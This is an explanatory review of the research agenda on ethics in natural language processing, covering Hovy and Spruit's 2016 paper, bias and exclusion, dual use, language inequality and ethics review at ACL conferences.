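# Ethics in natural language processing: the research agenda on the social impact of language technology

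## What did Hovy and Spruit argue in 2016, and how did a research agenda grow from it?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the study and development of computer systems that handle human language, such as machine translation, speech recognition and chatbots. Its main scholarly society, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), runs several leading conferences and keeps a free online archive of papers, the ACL Anthology. Researchers who work on ethics in NLP study how these systems harm people and what the field should do about it. Scattered work on the subject is older, but a shared agenda formed between 2016 and 2018. It began with a short position paper by Dirk Hovy, a computational linguist then at the University of Copenhagen, and Shannon Spruit, an ethicist of technology at Delft University of Technology. Two workshops on Ethics in NLP (EthNLP) followed.

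### Why text collections escaped ethical review

*The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (Hovy and Spruit, 2016) begins with the history of medical ethics. After the Nuremberg trials exposed the experiments of Nazi doctors, medical researchers adopted rules to protect the people they study. Research institutions now have committees, known in the United States as institutional review boards (IRBs), that approve or reject an experiment before it starts.

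NLP mostly fell outside this system because IRBs look mainly at experiments on people, while NLP researchers typically worked on corpora, collections of text that already existed. The text was often newswire, which had no strong link to any one author, or novels published long before. Hovy and Spruit argue that this created a distance between text and author, so research on the text could not affect the person who wrote it. As exceptions, they note that research on dialogue systems could need IRB approval and that a few papers had looked at the position of crowdworkers, who label data online for small payments.

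To show how little discussion there had been, Hovy and Spruit searched the ACL Anthology for "ethic*" and found three results: a panel discussion, a book review and one paper, which was mostly about the legal status and quality of datasets. The search is a crude measure of concern because, as Fort and Couillault point out in *Yes, We Care!*, many NLP articles raise ethical worries without mentioning them in the title or keywords. The crowdworker papers are an example. The search is better evidence that the field lacked a common vocabulary, which Hovy and Spruit tried to supply in their 2016 paper.

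By then, researchers were training models on social media posts written by living people, but the paper's central premise concerns language in general. People speak and write at a particular time and place, and their words carry traces of age, region, class and much else. A text therefore contains information about its author and situation, whether or not the author meant to disclose it. A model can use that information to infer things the author never stated. The same characteristics also affect how well the model handles that author's language. Neither effect requires an experiment on anybody, so the old test of whether a study involves human subjects no longer identifies the studies that can hurt people.

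Hovy and Spruit set privacy aside because they see it as a problem shared by all of data science. They focus on social justice, by which they mean equal opportunity for individuals and groups to access resources, make themselves heard and be represented in society.

### Exclusion and overgeneralization

Exclusion occurs when a system works worse for some people because their language is missing or rare in its training data. Standard training methods assume that every example is drawn independently from the same distribution, and therefore that all language resembles the sample. A model trained mostly on one group's usage will make more errors on everyone else's. Hovy and Spruit compare this with psychology, where most studies drew on participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies and researchers assumed the findings held for humanity. For NLP, they cite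 two studies from 2015, one of them co-written by Hovy, in which leading models scored significantly lower on the language of young people and ethnic minorities. This is a scientific flaw, and it also makes products built on such models harder for those groups to use.

The remedies are statistical too. Developers can discard some of the over-represented group's examples ("downsampling") to make the groups more balanced, or use known demographic statistics to guide the training. Downsampling is simple, as Hovy and Spruit say, but it adds no new text. If a dialect contributes only a few hundred sentences out of a million, cutting the other groups to that number would leave the model with very little to learn from.

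Overgeneralization arises in modelling, when a system assigns people traits or group membership on weak evidence and would do better to give no answer. Hovy and Spruit take the example of inferring a user's age or gender from text, a common NLP task used in recommendation and fraud detection. Mistakes such as addressing a woman as a man in an email, or congratulating a thirty-year-old on retiring, look harmless. But the same technique can predict religious views or sexual orientation if given the training data, and Hovy and Spruit ask whether anyone would accept the same error rate there. They add that relying on false positives can lead to "bias confirmation", which they don't define precisely. Presumably they mean that people take wrong labels as evidence for what they already believed about a group.

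The paper gives no figures for this, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose that 200 people in a population of 10,000 have some trait, and that a classifier is right 90% of the time for people with the trait and for people without it. It correctly flags 180 of the 200, but it also flags 10% of the other 9,800, which is 980 people. Of the 1,160 people flagged, about 84% do not have the trait. If half the population had the trait instead, as is roughly the case with gender, the same classifier would make 4,500 correct flags and 500 wrong ones, so only 10% of its flags would be wrong. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but a much larger share of its flags are wrong in the first because the trait is rare. Many of the traits that people have most reason to keep private are also rare.

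One of the paper's remedies is a confidence threshold, where the system flags a person only when its score is high enough and otherwise gives no answer. The table continues the illustration with two possible thresholds, again with invented results.

| Setting | People with the trait who are flagged (of 200) | People without it who are flagged (of 9,800) | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
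| No threshold | 180 | 980 | 84% |
| Moderate threshold | 120 | 98 | 45% |
| Strict threshold | 60 | 10 | 14% |

Despite this gain, the strict setting misses 140 of the 200. Whether the gain justifies those misses depends on what happens to a flagged person, which is the subject of Hovy and Spruit's guiding question: "would a false answer be worse than no answer?" Another of their remedies, error weighting, quantifies the answer. If a wrong flag does nine times as much damage as a missed one, the system should flag somebody only when the probability of the trait is above 90%. Without a threshold, the average flagged person in the illustration has a probability of about 16%. They also suggest a dummy label, so that a classifier need not force everyone into one of the available categories. All of this depends on confidence scores that match real frequencies, because a threshold won't filter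 out a model's errors about a group if the model is highly confident in them.

### Exposure and dual use

The next problem, topic overexposure, comes from the choice of what to study, and Hovy and Spruit say less about how to fix it. They base the idea on the availability heuristic, a finding from psychology that people judge things they can easily recall to be more important. People guess, for example, that cities they recognize are larger than cities they do not. Hovy and Spruit worry that if study after study found one group's language harder to process, readers might come to think of the group itself as difficult or abnormal.

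This is in tension with their first concern. Researchers detect exclusion by publishing studies showing that systems do worse on a given group's language, but a run of such studies is the kind of overexposure Hovy and Spruit fear. They do not discuss this conflict. Much seems to depend on whether researchers attribute the failure to the system or to the speakers. Hovy and Spruit do advise asking beforehand whether a project feeds an existing bias, but they admit that there are no easy solutions and that the effect may become clear only in hindsight.

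Underexposure is the opposite case. Hovy and Spruit found that in a random sample of Twitter data from 2013, 11 of the 31 most frequent languages had no treebank, a collection of sentences annotated for grammar that developers need to train and test a parser. Even fewer languages had data annotated for meaning than had treebanks. The count describes the resources of a decade ago, but the explanation for it does not depend on the date. English offers the biggest market, and its ready-made tools make new ideas easy to try, while work on another language has to start with building the basic models. Researchers therefore stay with English, which reinforces the gap. Hovy and Spruit suspect that this has also shaped the field's methods, and ask whether researchers would have relied so heavily on n-gram models, which count short sequences of words, if English had the rich word endings of Finnish.

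Dual use, the last problem, would remain even if researchers solved all the others. Hovy and Spruit use the term broadly, for the harmful unintended consequences of research, including what other people do with it. Analysis of writing style can identify the author of a historical text, but it can also unmask a political dissident. Methods that decode slang can help censors, and methods that detect fake reviews can help people write them. In another of their examples, nobody intends harm, but educational software that handles non-standard language badly may end up enforcing the standard. Later authors narrowed the term to intentional misuse.

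Hovy and Spruit also discuss funding in connection with dual use. They cite a history of the ACL according to which workshops funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, helped form the field in the 1990s. They note that some scholars refuse military money on moral grounds, and they leave that decision to the individual. They conclude that a single researcher can hardly deal with dual use, which needs a concerted effort by the community. They do not say what that effort should involve beyond raising awareness and leading the discussion in an informed way.

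### Who should lead the debate

Hovy and Spruit believed that ethical discussion is more constructive when practitioners lead it, because they saw the public debate as full of fear of the unknown and unrealistic expectations. In their view, people either dismissed AI or exaggerated its dangers. One press article they cite reported that Bill Gates shared Elon Musk's fear of AI wiping out humanity. They attributed the "frantic" public discussion partly to overexposure, which explains why people might be afraid but not whether their fears are justified. They don't examine any particular claim about the dangers of AI, so their view that people exaggerated those dangers is an opinion.

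The case for a debate run by practitioners has some support from a survey that Fort and Couillault ran in September 2015. Of the 200 NLP researchers and industry staff who completed it, 91% thought the public unaware of the limits and possibilities of the field's tools. But only 52.5% considered themselves responsible for the uses of what they create, and 44.5% did not. The share who decline responsibility may well be higher in the field at large, because the respondents had volunteered and Fort and Couillault admit that their questions leaned towards a concern for ethics. On these figures, practitioners would be well informed about the technology but divided about whether they are responsible for its effects. Hovy and Spruit did not propose to leave ethicists out, as their own collaboration shows, but they stated no role in the discussion for the people affected by the systems.

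### The French precursors

The University of Washington's *Societal Impact of NLP* course slides credit the 2016 paper with raising awareness "within English-language NLP circles". The qualification is fair, because French researchers had started earlier, and they wrote the one substantial paper found in the Anthology search. In *Evaluating Corpora Documentation with regards to the Ethics and Big Data Charter*, Couillault, Fort and colleagues (2014) presented a questionnaire for dataset makers to record how they built a dataset, who did the work and on what legal terms. They then checked whether the most frequently cited language resources gave this information on their websites or in their main articles. All of them named a contact person, and half stated a licence. About 71% had involved human labour, but none of these disclosed the workers' type of contract or form of pay.

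Fort and Couillault concede that people seldom used the charter to document language resources, though they found that talking about it aroused interest. Meetings had more effect. Fort, Adda and Cohen (2016), in *Éthique et traitement automatique des langues et de la parole*, trace the movement to a study day that ATALA, the French NLP association, held on 22 November 2014 for about sixty participants. The ETeRNAL workshop followed in Caen on 22 June 2015. Its call for papers, which Fort (2015) circulated as *Workshop on NLP and Ethics*, was blunter than anything in Hovy and Spruit. It said that researchers could not pretend to be ignorant of the abuses and crimes that NLP tools make possible, and asked whether they should become whistle-blowers. One paper at Caen offered a typology of risk factors for language technology, a year before Hovy and Spruit published their categories.

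Fort and colleagues observed in 2016 that ethical problems with data had so far drawn much more attention than problems with language processing itself. Hovy and Spruit wrote about the processing instead, in English and for the ACL's annual meeting, where much of the field would see their paper.

### The EthNLP workshops

The first EthNLP workshop took place in Valencia on 4 April 2017, alongside the conference of the ACL's European chapter. Hovy and Spruit organized it with Margaret Mitchell of Google, Emily M. Bender of the University of Washington, Michael Strube of the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies (HITS) and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research. According to the proceedings, ACL's *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (2017), the organizers selected thirteen papers and gave each of the four oral presentations a discussant from outside its authors' area of expertise. The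 2016 paper had started from the gap between NLP and medicine, and Strube wanted to close it. In *The Dark Side of Natural Language Processing* (2017), HITS's announcement of the workshop, he argued that computational linguistics should meet the same standards as medical research.

In one of the papers, *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, Larson (2017) applied the principles behind American IRB review to a routine NLP practice, labelling authors as male or female. These principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979 and are respect for persons, beneficence, and justice in how the burdens and benefits of research fall. Larson found that hardly any of the reviewed studies defined gender, and that many did not explain how they had assigned it. In one study, the researchers had collected Twitter users by way of sororities, fraternities and hygiene products for men or women,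 then predicted the users' gender from their tweets. Larson objected that this uses people's linguistic behaviour both to assign the label and to predict it. The result can only confirm the researchers' assumptions about how men and women write.

Under Larson's guidelines, researchers should state their theory of gender, use gender as a variable only if the research question needs it, explain how they assigned the categories, and respect the difficulty some people have in choosing one. A reviewer objected that the advice to leave gender out could discourage people from checking their systems for bias. Larson answered that such a check needs gender as a variable, so the advice does not rule it out. Larson also urged peer reviewers to expect this kind of explanation and warned against treating ethics as a checklist. The field's conferences later introduced an ethics review and a checklist.

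Another Valencia paper, Tatman's (2017) *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, reported the kind of check the reviewer had in mind. Tatman counted the errors in YouTube's automatic captions for videos in which people read out a list of words to show off their accents. The 80 speakers were eight men and eight women from each of California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. The captions were reliably worse for Scottish speakers than for Americans or New Zealanders, and they were also worse for women than for men. Population size does not explain the Scottish result, since New Zealand has fewer people than Scotland but its speakers got better captions. Tatman suspected unbalanced training data but could not test this because the system was proprietary.

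The test was hard for the software because the words were isolated, which left the speech recognizer without context, and were chosen because people pronounce them differently. Tatman also does not explain how the speakers' gender was determined, an omission that Larson had criticized in others. In *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, Tatman and Kasten (2017) compared YouTube's captions with Microsoft's Bing Speech on four American dialects. Contrary to the earlier result, they found no reliable difference between men and women in either system. The accuracy of YouTube's captions again differed by dialect, and also by race, with the lowest error rate for white speakers. Bing's differences were not statistically reliable. This work therefore provides stronger evidence of exclusion by dialect than by gender, and results for one company's system do not carry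 over to another's.

*A Quantitative Study of Data in the NLP community* (Mieskes, 2017) found that many NLP publications relied on data that researchers had gathered automatically from the web, and that few gave details of how they had treated potentially sensitive material. Hovy and Spruit had described the same situation, in which researchers used text from living people but kept habits formed when the field worked with newswire.

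The second workshop met in New Orleans on 5 June 2018. Hovy, Mitchell and Strube organized it again, now with the philosopher Mark Alfano. The programme included a study of gender and race bias in two hundred sentiment analysis systems, which judge whether a text is positive or negative, and another on how voice assistants respond to sexual harassment. The organizers report in the proceedings, ACL's *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (2018), that they received fewer submissions than the year before, though interest may not have dropped. Fort and Amblard (2018), in *Éthique et traitement automatique des langues*, noticed the same decline at another workshop that year and wondered whether the field had reached a turning point, because ethics was moving into the main conferences at the same time. They give no figures for how many papers moved. But the general calls for papers of TALN, the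 French NLP conference, and LREC, the main conference on language resources, now listed ethics among their topics, and the ACL had included it under multidisciplinary work.

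## How has the account of bias, exclusion and dual use changed since 2016?

As ethics moved from workshops into the main conferences, papers on bias multiplied. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) collected 146 that had appeared by May 2020 and concluded that most never examined what bias is. Other researchers revised the ideas of exclusion and dual use, partly by counting what Hovy and Spruit had only described.

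### What counts as bias

Blodgett and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology for "bias" and "fairness", followed the citations in both directions and checked the leading conferences in neighbouring fields. They left out research on speech, then sorted each paper twice, by the harm stated as its motivation and by the harm its technique measured or reduced.

The sorting relies on an older distinction between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, for example when a program that screens job applications ranks women lower. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or fails to recognize that it exists, even if nobody loses a resource or opportunity as a result. A search engine that returns stereotypes about a group causes this kind of harm.

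| Category | Papers that gave it as a motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable links between a system's behaviour and a group's typical language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

A paper can appear in several rows, and the table omits 20 surveys and frameworks. The counts depend on how Blodgett and colleagues read each paper, but the gap in the top row is too large for differences in interpretation to explain. Thirty papers gave unfair allocation as a motivation, but only four did anything to measure or reduce it. Many of the others studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. These papers warned that stereotypes in the embeddings might distort the filtering of job applications,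 but measured only the stereotypes. In the bottom row, 23 papers gave a vague reason or none, yet every technique measured something definite.

Blodgett and colleagues argue that "bias" means little unless an author says which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why. Researchers had used "racial bias" both for how text depicts people, as when embeddings place African American names closer to unpleasant words, and for how a system treats writers, as when software scores tweets in African-American English as more offensive. Calling either one bias implies that the system should behave differently, and that judgement needs a reason. In the case of the tweets, a platform may delete more of these speakers' posts, readers may come to think worse of the dialect, and speakers may have to change how they write. Counting deleted posts would not show whether speakers had changed how they write.

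"Language (Technology) is Power" (2020) recommends that researchers draw on sociolinguistics and related fields, spell out their moral reasoning, and work with the communities that a system affects. That work includes asking who decides whether to build the system.

### Five places where bias enters

Hovy took a more technical line in a later paper with Shrimai Prabhumoye of Carnegie Mellon University. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, trace bias through the steps of building a system and offer counter-measures for each:

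- **Data.** Many tools for grammatical analysis learned from newswire of the 1980s and 1990s, so they expect everyone to write like a journalist of that time. Developers can document and rebalance the data.
- **Annotation.** People who label text may mistake another group's harmless banter for hate speech. Developers can choose annotators who share the authors' linguistic norms, or train the ones they have.
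- **Input representations.** Embeddings relate "woman" to "homemaker" as they relate "man" to "programmer". Methods for removing such associations usually only mask them.
- **Models.** Training can amplify a pattern in the data, and models answer even when they cannot know. Developers can test separately for each group of users.
- **Research design.** Researchers choose languages and topics for which data is at hand. Hovy and Prabhumoye suggest asking whether one would still do the study if the data were harder to get.

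This kind of list helps a developer find a fix. In the case of the tweets, Blodgett and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators were significantly less likely to mark African-American English as offensive once they had been told about possible dialect differences. The labels were therefore at least part of the problem, and better instructions for annotators take little effort to write.

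The list is less help in deciding what to repair. Hovy and Prabhumoye define bias as a mismatch between the ideal and actual distributions of labels and user attributes, so somebody has to choose the ideal. In their example, a translation system turns a Turkish sentence with gender-neutral pronouns into "He is a doctor, she is a nurse". The ideal might be an even split of pronouns, or one that follows employment statistics. Hovy and Prabhumoye would prefer the system to report that it cannot translate the sentence, which recalls the 2016 question of whether a false answer is worse than none. Their preference is reasonable, but it is a moral judgement of the kind that Blodgett and colleagues want authors to defend openly.

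Their own approach has the opposite weakness. A developer can use it to conclude that deleted posts matter more than a small difference in accuracy, or that nobody should build the detector, but it provides no way to measure or fix a fault. They also argue that any technique will be incomplete unless it helps to dismantle the racial hierarchies behind the technology. A developer with a faulty detector can't meet that standard, but the fault may still be worth fixing.

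### Describing the data

The first practical proposal for addressing exclusion was better documentation. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Bender and Friedman asked authors to describe whose language a dataset contains. In earlier counts at two conferences, between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language studied, which always appeared to be English.

A data statement records why the curators chose the texts and which variety of the language they contain, for example English as spoken in Palo Alto. It gives the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class of both the speakers and the annotators, because the annotators' background affects how they read what they label. It also covers the situation in which people spoke or wrote, and the genre and topic. The full version accompanies the dataset, and every paper that uses it includes a summary of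 60 to 100 words. The French charter of 2014 had mainly covered how a dataset was made.

Bender and Friedman illustrate the benefit with an invented case. An American hospital shares a system that detects disease outbreaks from tweets, and a hospital in Abuja installs it. The system performs badly there because one component was trained only on edited American and British English and discards many Nigerian tweets as not English. With a data statement, the staff in Abuja could have seen the mismatch beforehand and asked for a different component. They would still have needed someone to supply one, and Bender and Friedman acknowledge that data statements do not solve the whole problem of bias.

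They also tried the form on a collection of about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech. They had no direct information on the tweeters' gender or class, and knew only the countries of the 1,065 crowdworkers. They consider it useful to state such gaps. But for a language model trained on much of the web, most entries about speakers would presumably be "unknown".

Bender and Friedman also described a scenario in which compulsory data statements have side effects. The ACL requires them in 2028, and papers from under-represented regions decline because their authors can't satisfy the rules. Other researchers stop making datasets and reuse old ones, whose statements they can copy. Bender and Friedman therefore advised wide voluntary use before any standard was set, with mentoring for newcomers. In *Data statements from technical concept to community practice*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman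 aimed to improve the form and get more of the community to use it.

### Counting the languages

In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) examined the available data as a whole instead of one dataset at a time. They sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, a proxy for unlabelled text. The top class has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese, with 2.5 billion speakers. The bottom class has 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, with about a billion speakers and virtually no data of either kind.

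The two measures mattered separately because models had begun to learn mostly from unlabelled text. Joshi and colleagues expected this shift to help languages such as Indonesian and Hebrew, which have a strong web presence but too few labelled datasets, and to leave the bottom class further behind. Hovy and Spruit's 2016 count of treebanks could not have shown this difference because treebanks are labelled data.

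The gap also limits what models learn about language. A database of the world's grammars divides its features into 1,139 categories, and 549 of them occur only in languages from the three lowest classes. Amharic has nine of these neglected categories, while its relative Arabic has none. When matching sentences with English ones, a multilingual model had an error rate of 61% for Amharic and 8% for Arabic. Joshi and colleagues link the errors to the unfamiliar grammar, but Amharic also has little data, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

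A more recent count suggests that the concentration has grown. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) covered 6,003 languages, using archived copies of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models and datasets, from each December between 2020 and 2025. English gained up to 50,000 models a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four. Among languages that have any models, the number of speakers explains only about 30% of the variation in model numbers. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Occhini and colleagues attribute the advantage of European languages partly to the EU's support for minority languages.

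These figures show where developers put their effort, and Occhini and colleagues note that they do not measure how well any model works. The fifty-thousandth English model adds little for English speakers, while a large multilingual model counts once even though it might serve Igbo speakers tolerably or badly. To check whether multilingual models distorted the result, Occhini and colleagues removed them, and concentration rose from 0.91 to 0.97 on the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one language has everything. But this check removes the systems that speakers of smaller languages are most likely to use. A count by language also cannot reveal gaps within English, such as the one Tatman found for Scottish speakers in YouTube's captions.

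### Two meanings of dual use

In 2016, dual use covered any harmful unintended consequence of research. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) restricts the term to the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. This definition excludes side effects, such as a translation system reproducing gender stereotypes, as well as tasks whose main purpose is harmful.

They justify the change partly by saying that the 2016 definition excludes malicious reuse. That seems mistaken, because Hovy and Spruit's examples include unmasking dissidents and helping censors, which users do deliberately even though the researcher never intended it. The narrower definition does exclude harm that nobody intends, as in Hovy and Spruit's example of educational software.

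Kaffee and colleagues also count "violence" as harm but exclude "sanction", which they describe as violence that those in power perceive as justified. This restriction is harder to defend. Read literally, it would exempt a government's surveillance of dissidents if the government considers it legitimate. I doubt they intend this, since surveillance is among the harms they report from their survey of NLP researchers and practitioners.

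That survey ran from April to June 2022. Of 256 participants, 48 completed it, nearly all of them in Europe or North America. Of the 48, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, 46% thought about it often or always, and about 32% took no steps to prevent misuse. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to finish the questionnaire, so the share who take no steps may be higher among other researchers.

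### Who may rule a task out of bounds?

*Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019), published at the ACL conference EMNLP, became the test case for tasks whose main use may be harmful. It describes a model that predicts the sentence for each charge in a Chinese criminal case from the prosecution's account. The data were 238,749 cases from records published by the Supreme People's Court. The model predicted the exact term for 9% of charges and came within 20% of it for 43%, so most of its predictions were off by more than 20%.

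Chen and colleagues themselves warned that the model could learn past discrimination and that judges might depend on it too much. They still recommended using it as "one anonymous checker" in the review phase, where other judges check a presiding judge's decision.

In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) examined the paper using questions from data statements and a similar scheme. The dataset omitted first names but kept surnames and other details that could identify a defendant. The paper did not mention ethical review or contact with defendants or court officials. The dataset would still include a conviction that a court later annulled. Their main objection was to the intended use, and they thought it arguable that algorithms should have no part in decisions about a person's freedom.

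The reviewers could hardly have rejected the paper on these grounds, because the call for papers' ethics requirements covered only anonymity, duplicate submission, originality and the truth of the results. The following year, EMNLP reserved the right to reject papers for ethical reasons. Leins and colleagues welcomed this as a first step but doubted that the ACL should act as gatekeeper or had the resources to do so. Sometimes states decide instead. Leins and colleagues note that France made it a crime to analyse a judge's decisions by algorithm, punishable by five years in prison. A ban that broad also prevents analysis that can reveal whether judges treat defendants differently by race.

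Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021), in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, defended the research on grounds of academic freedom. They would presume that a study may go ahead unless critics show that harm is significantly probable. They saw no evidence that Chinese authorities planned to let such a system decide cases, though they admitted that they were not experts on Chinese law. They also warned that reviewers may impose their own region's standards on researchers who don't share them. Both had worked on predicting the decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, so they had a stake in the question.

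Tsarapatsanis and Aletras's presumption makes most sense when the feared harm depends on misuse by outsiders. Here the system's own developers had recommended using it in court, so the critics did not invent that possibility. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras have a stronger argument about the dataset, because the court had already published the records. Neither side gives defendants a say in the decision.

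*The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023) offers a way to avoid a ban. It finds that many proposals and datasets in legal NLP focus on judges, and argues that automating judges carries ethical risks that better technology would not remove. It recommends that researchers focus more on the work of lawyers.

### What researchers say and write about misuse

In 2024 the ACL's executive board asked its special interest groups about forbidden topics. That October, the group for natural language generation, the production of text by computer, sent a survey to its mailing list of 400 to 500 people. Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, reports 23 replies, or roughly 5%, and says they are presumably not representative. The survey collected no information about respondents, so it can't show whether views differ between industry and universities.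 Respondents named harms ranging from disinformation and scams to the loss of creative jobs and linguistic diversity, but Van Miltenburg doesn't report how many named each one.

Only seven respondents said that some topics were ethically or legally off limits. Their examples included impersonation, manipulative text and military applications, though van Miltenburg thinks there can be good reasons to study each. Even the people interested enough to reply did not agree on which topics should be forbidden.

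One respondent called it "ridiculous" to ask about potential harms, since matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink could do damage in creative hands. Another complained that nothing here is specific to language generation. Van Miltenburg concedes that people can misuse anything, but replies that academics hold a privileged position, paid to acquire and share knowledge, and so should ask what kind of society they want and how their work affects it. This is a good reason to think about misuse, but it doesn't meet the second objection. The survey's results suggest a better answer, which is that language generation lets one person write personalized scam messages or disinformation on a large scale, and a hammer does not. A further respondent said that nobody has to use AI, to which van Miltenburg answers that nearly all the harms on the list come from other people's use of it.

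Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) read 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language technology, where misuse is an obvious concern, for *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*. Forty-one contained no discussion of ethics. Some authors, especially those proposing a defence, said their work carried no risk, while others warned that criminals could study a defence to get around it. English featured in 97% of the papers, and only one dealt with a truly low-resource language, Tibetan.

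A paper's authors may have considered an issue without mentioning it, and the earliest papers in the sample predate the conferences' ethics sections. Definitions also affect the results. Lent and colleagues recorded misuse and dual use separately, and found that 37% of the papers mentioned misuse and none discussed dual use. Kaffee and colleagues equate dual use with malicious reuse, so much of that 37% would count as dual use under their definition.

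Standard practice in cybersecurity is to warn the makers of an affected system before publication, but none of the 80 papers reported doing so. In some cases there may have been nobody to warn, because the researchers tested small models they had trained themselves. But other researchers tested models released by Google, Meta and OpenAI.

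## How does ethics review at ACL conferences work, and does it change research?

In March 2020 the ACL adopted the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. This gave ACL reviewers the ethical standard they had lacked for the prison-term paper. The code asks members to avoid harm, respect privacy and assess the risks of the systems they build. EMNLP 2020 was the first ACL conference to cite the code in a call for papers, according to the ethics chairs of NAACL, the conference of the ACL's North American chapter.

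EMNLP improvised its first ethics review in 2020, calling in two ethics chairs, Karën Fort and Dirk Hovy, only after the reviewers had finished. Ethics chairs now record their figures for their successors in ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*. Of the 15 papers listed for 2020, eight were conditionally accepted, meaning the authors had to make specified changes, and six were rejected. No later conference on record has rejected so large a share, presumably because only the most worrying papers reached Fort and Hovy.

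### The first full committee

The ethics chairs of NAACL 2021, Fort and Emily Bender, planned further ahead. They recruited 38 ethics reviewers from 22 countries and published guidance a month before the submission deadline. Authors could add an optional section on ethical considerations that didn't count toward the page limit. The ordinary reviewers, who judged the science, flagged any paper they thought needed an ethics review.

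Reviewers flagged 156 of 1,967 submissions, about 8%, for ethics review. Bender and Fort removed the mistaken flags, mostly cases where a reviewer had ticked the box without giving a reason, which left 113 papers. Each went to two ethics reviewers who worked in a different country from the authors, which lowered the risk of reprisals against the reviewers at home. The ethics reviewers looked for ethical problems in the research and in how the paper described it, and suggested improvements.

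Bender and Fort then made recommendations on only 30 papers, because the others were already heading for rejection. They advised the conference to accept 11 as they stood, accept 15 conditionally and reject four on ethical grounds.

The programme chairs, who choose a conference's papers, made the decision. In NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, they report seven conditional acceptances, of which six were published and one was rejected. Their slides, *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021), also give 13 conditional recommendations instead of 15. The lower figure may leave out the smaller industry and demonstration tracks, where the ethics chairs handled the conditions themselves. Neither account explains why there were so many fewer conditional acceptances than conditional recommendations.

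To meet the conditions in a sample letter from the slides, the authors had to discuss how their technology could fail, whom a failure might harm, whether the technology worked equally well for different groups, and what malicious uses regulators should know about. Most of the seven papers needed clearer accounts of how the researchers had treated human participants or complied with websites' terms of service. Authors can meet such conditions by adding a few paragraphs, without changing their experiments. Hakkani-Tur and colleagues acknowledge that some of the research needed rethinking and that publication is too late a stage for that.

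Bender and Fort described their goals as "in the first instance pedagogical" and considered a punitive process counter-productive. They had not expected to fix finished studies. They obtained ethics reviews even for papers that were bound to be rejected on other grounds, so that the authors could learn from the comments. The number of rejections is therefore a poor measure of their success. What authors did in their next project would be a better one, but neither set of chairs reports checking this.

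*ACL 2025 Ethics Tutorial* (Benotti, Ducel and colleagues, 2025) documents a tutorial in Vienna with the same educational aim, so that others can reuse it. Participants looked for the ethical problems in invented abstracts on subjects such as collecting social media data or using language models in healthcare. The organizers describe two groups of about ten people, so any wider effect will depend on teachers using the materials.

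### Conference committees or institutional boards?

NAACL's programme chairs concluded that a conference is the wrong place for most ethics review. An institutional review board can spend several months discussing a study's plan with the researchers and having them revise it, whereas a conference committee has a few weeks to review a finished paper. The chairs also felt unqualified to interpret terms of service when the committee and the authors cited different clauses. They wanted to leave questions about human participants to institutional review boards and legal questions to universities' lawyers, and suggested a standing ACL board for researchers who have access to neither.

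Bender and Fort answered that an institutional board decides whether researchers should carry out a study, while a conference decides whether to publish it. The programme chairs thought these two questions were essentially the same.

The programme chairs are right about the timing, but institutional boards rarely see the kind of NLP research that Hovy and Spruit worried about. *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021) examined 58 papers from the main conferences and journals that mentioned such a board. Most had sought approval for collecting or annotating data. Only one had sought it for a new use of an existing dataset, and only one for a whole system. A board that approves the treatment of annotators may never consider whether a court should use the resulting software. If conferences treated that approval as sufficient, as the programme chairs proposed, nobody else would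 have to consider the question either. The chairs did say that researchers should educate the boards about AI's effects on society.

### Who may reject a paper?

At ACL 2021, an area chair, who oversees the reviewing in one subfield, rejected a paper on ethical grounds without leaving the decision to the ethics committee. The programme chairs asked the committee for its opinion, and it let the rejection stand. In ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021), the committee argued that ethical problems are flaws in method, as relevant to a paper's validity as an error in a proof, so ordinary reviewers should feel free to reject a paper because of them. ACL's current *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* takes the same position.

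The main reason for doubt is how reviewers have used their power to flag papers. About 50 of the 247 papers referred to the ACL 2021 committee should not have been. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complain in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that most flags still come with no reason, or with an entry such as "None". Other reviewers flag a paper because it lacks an ethics section, which is optional. A reviewer who cannot explain a flag should not reject a paper on the same basis. But many unexplained flags may be mistakes in filling out the form, whereas a rejection normally comes with written reasons that the authors can dispute.

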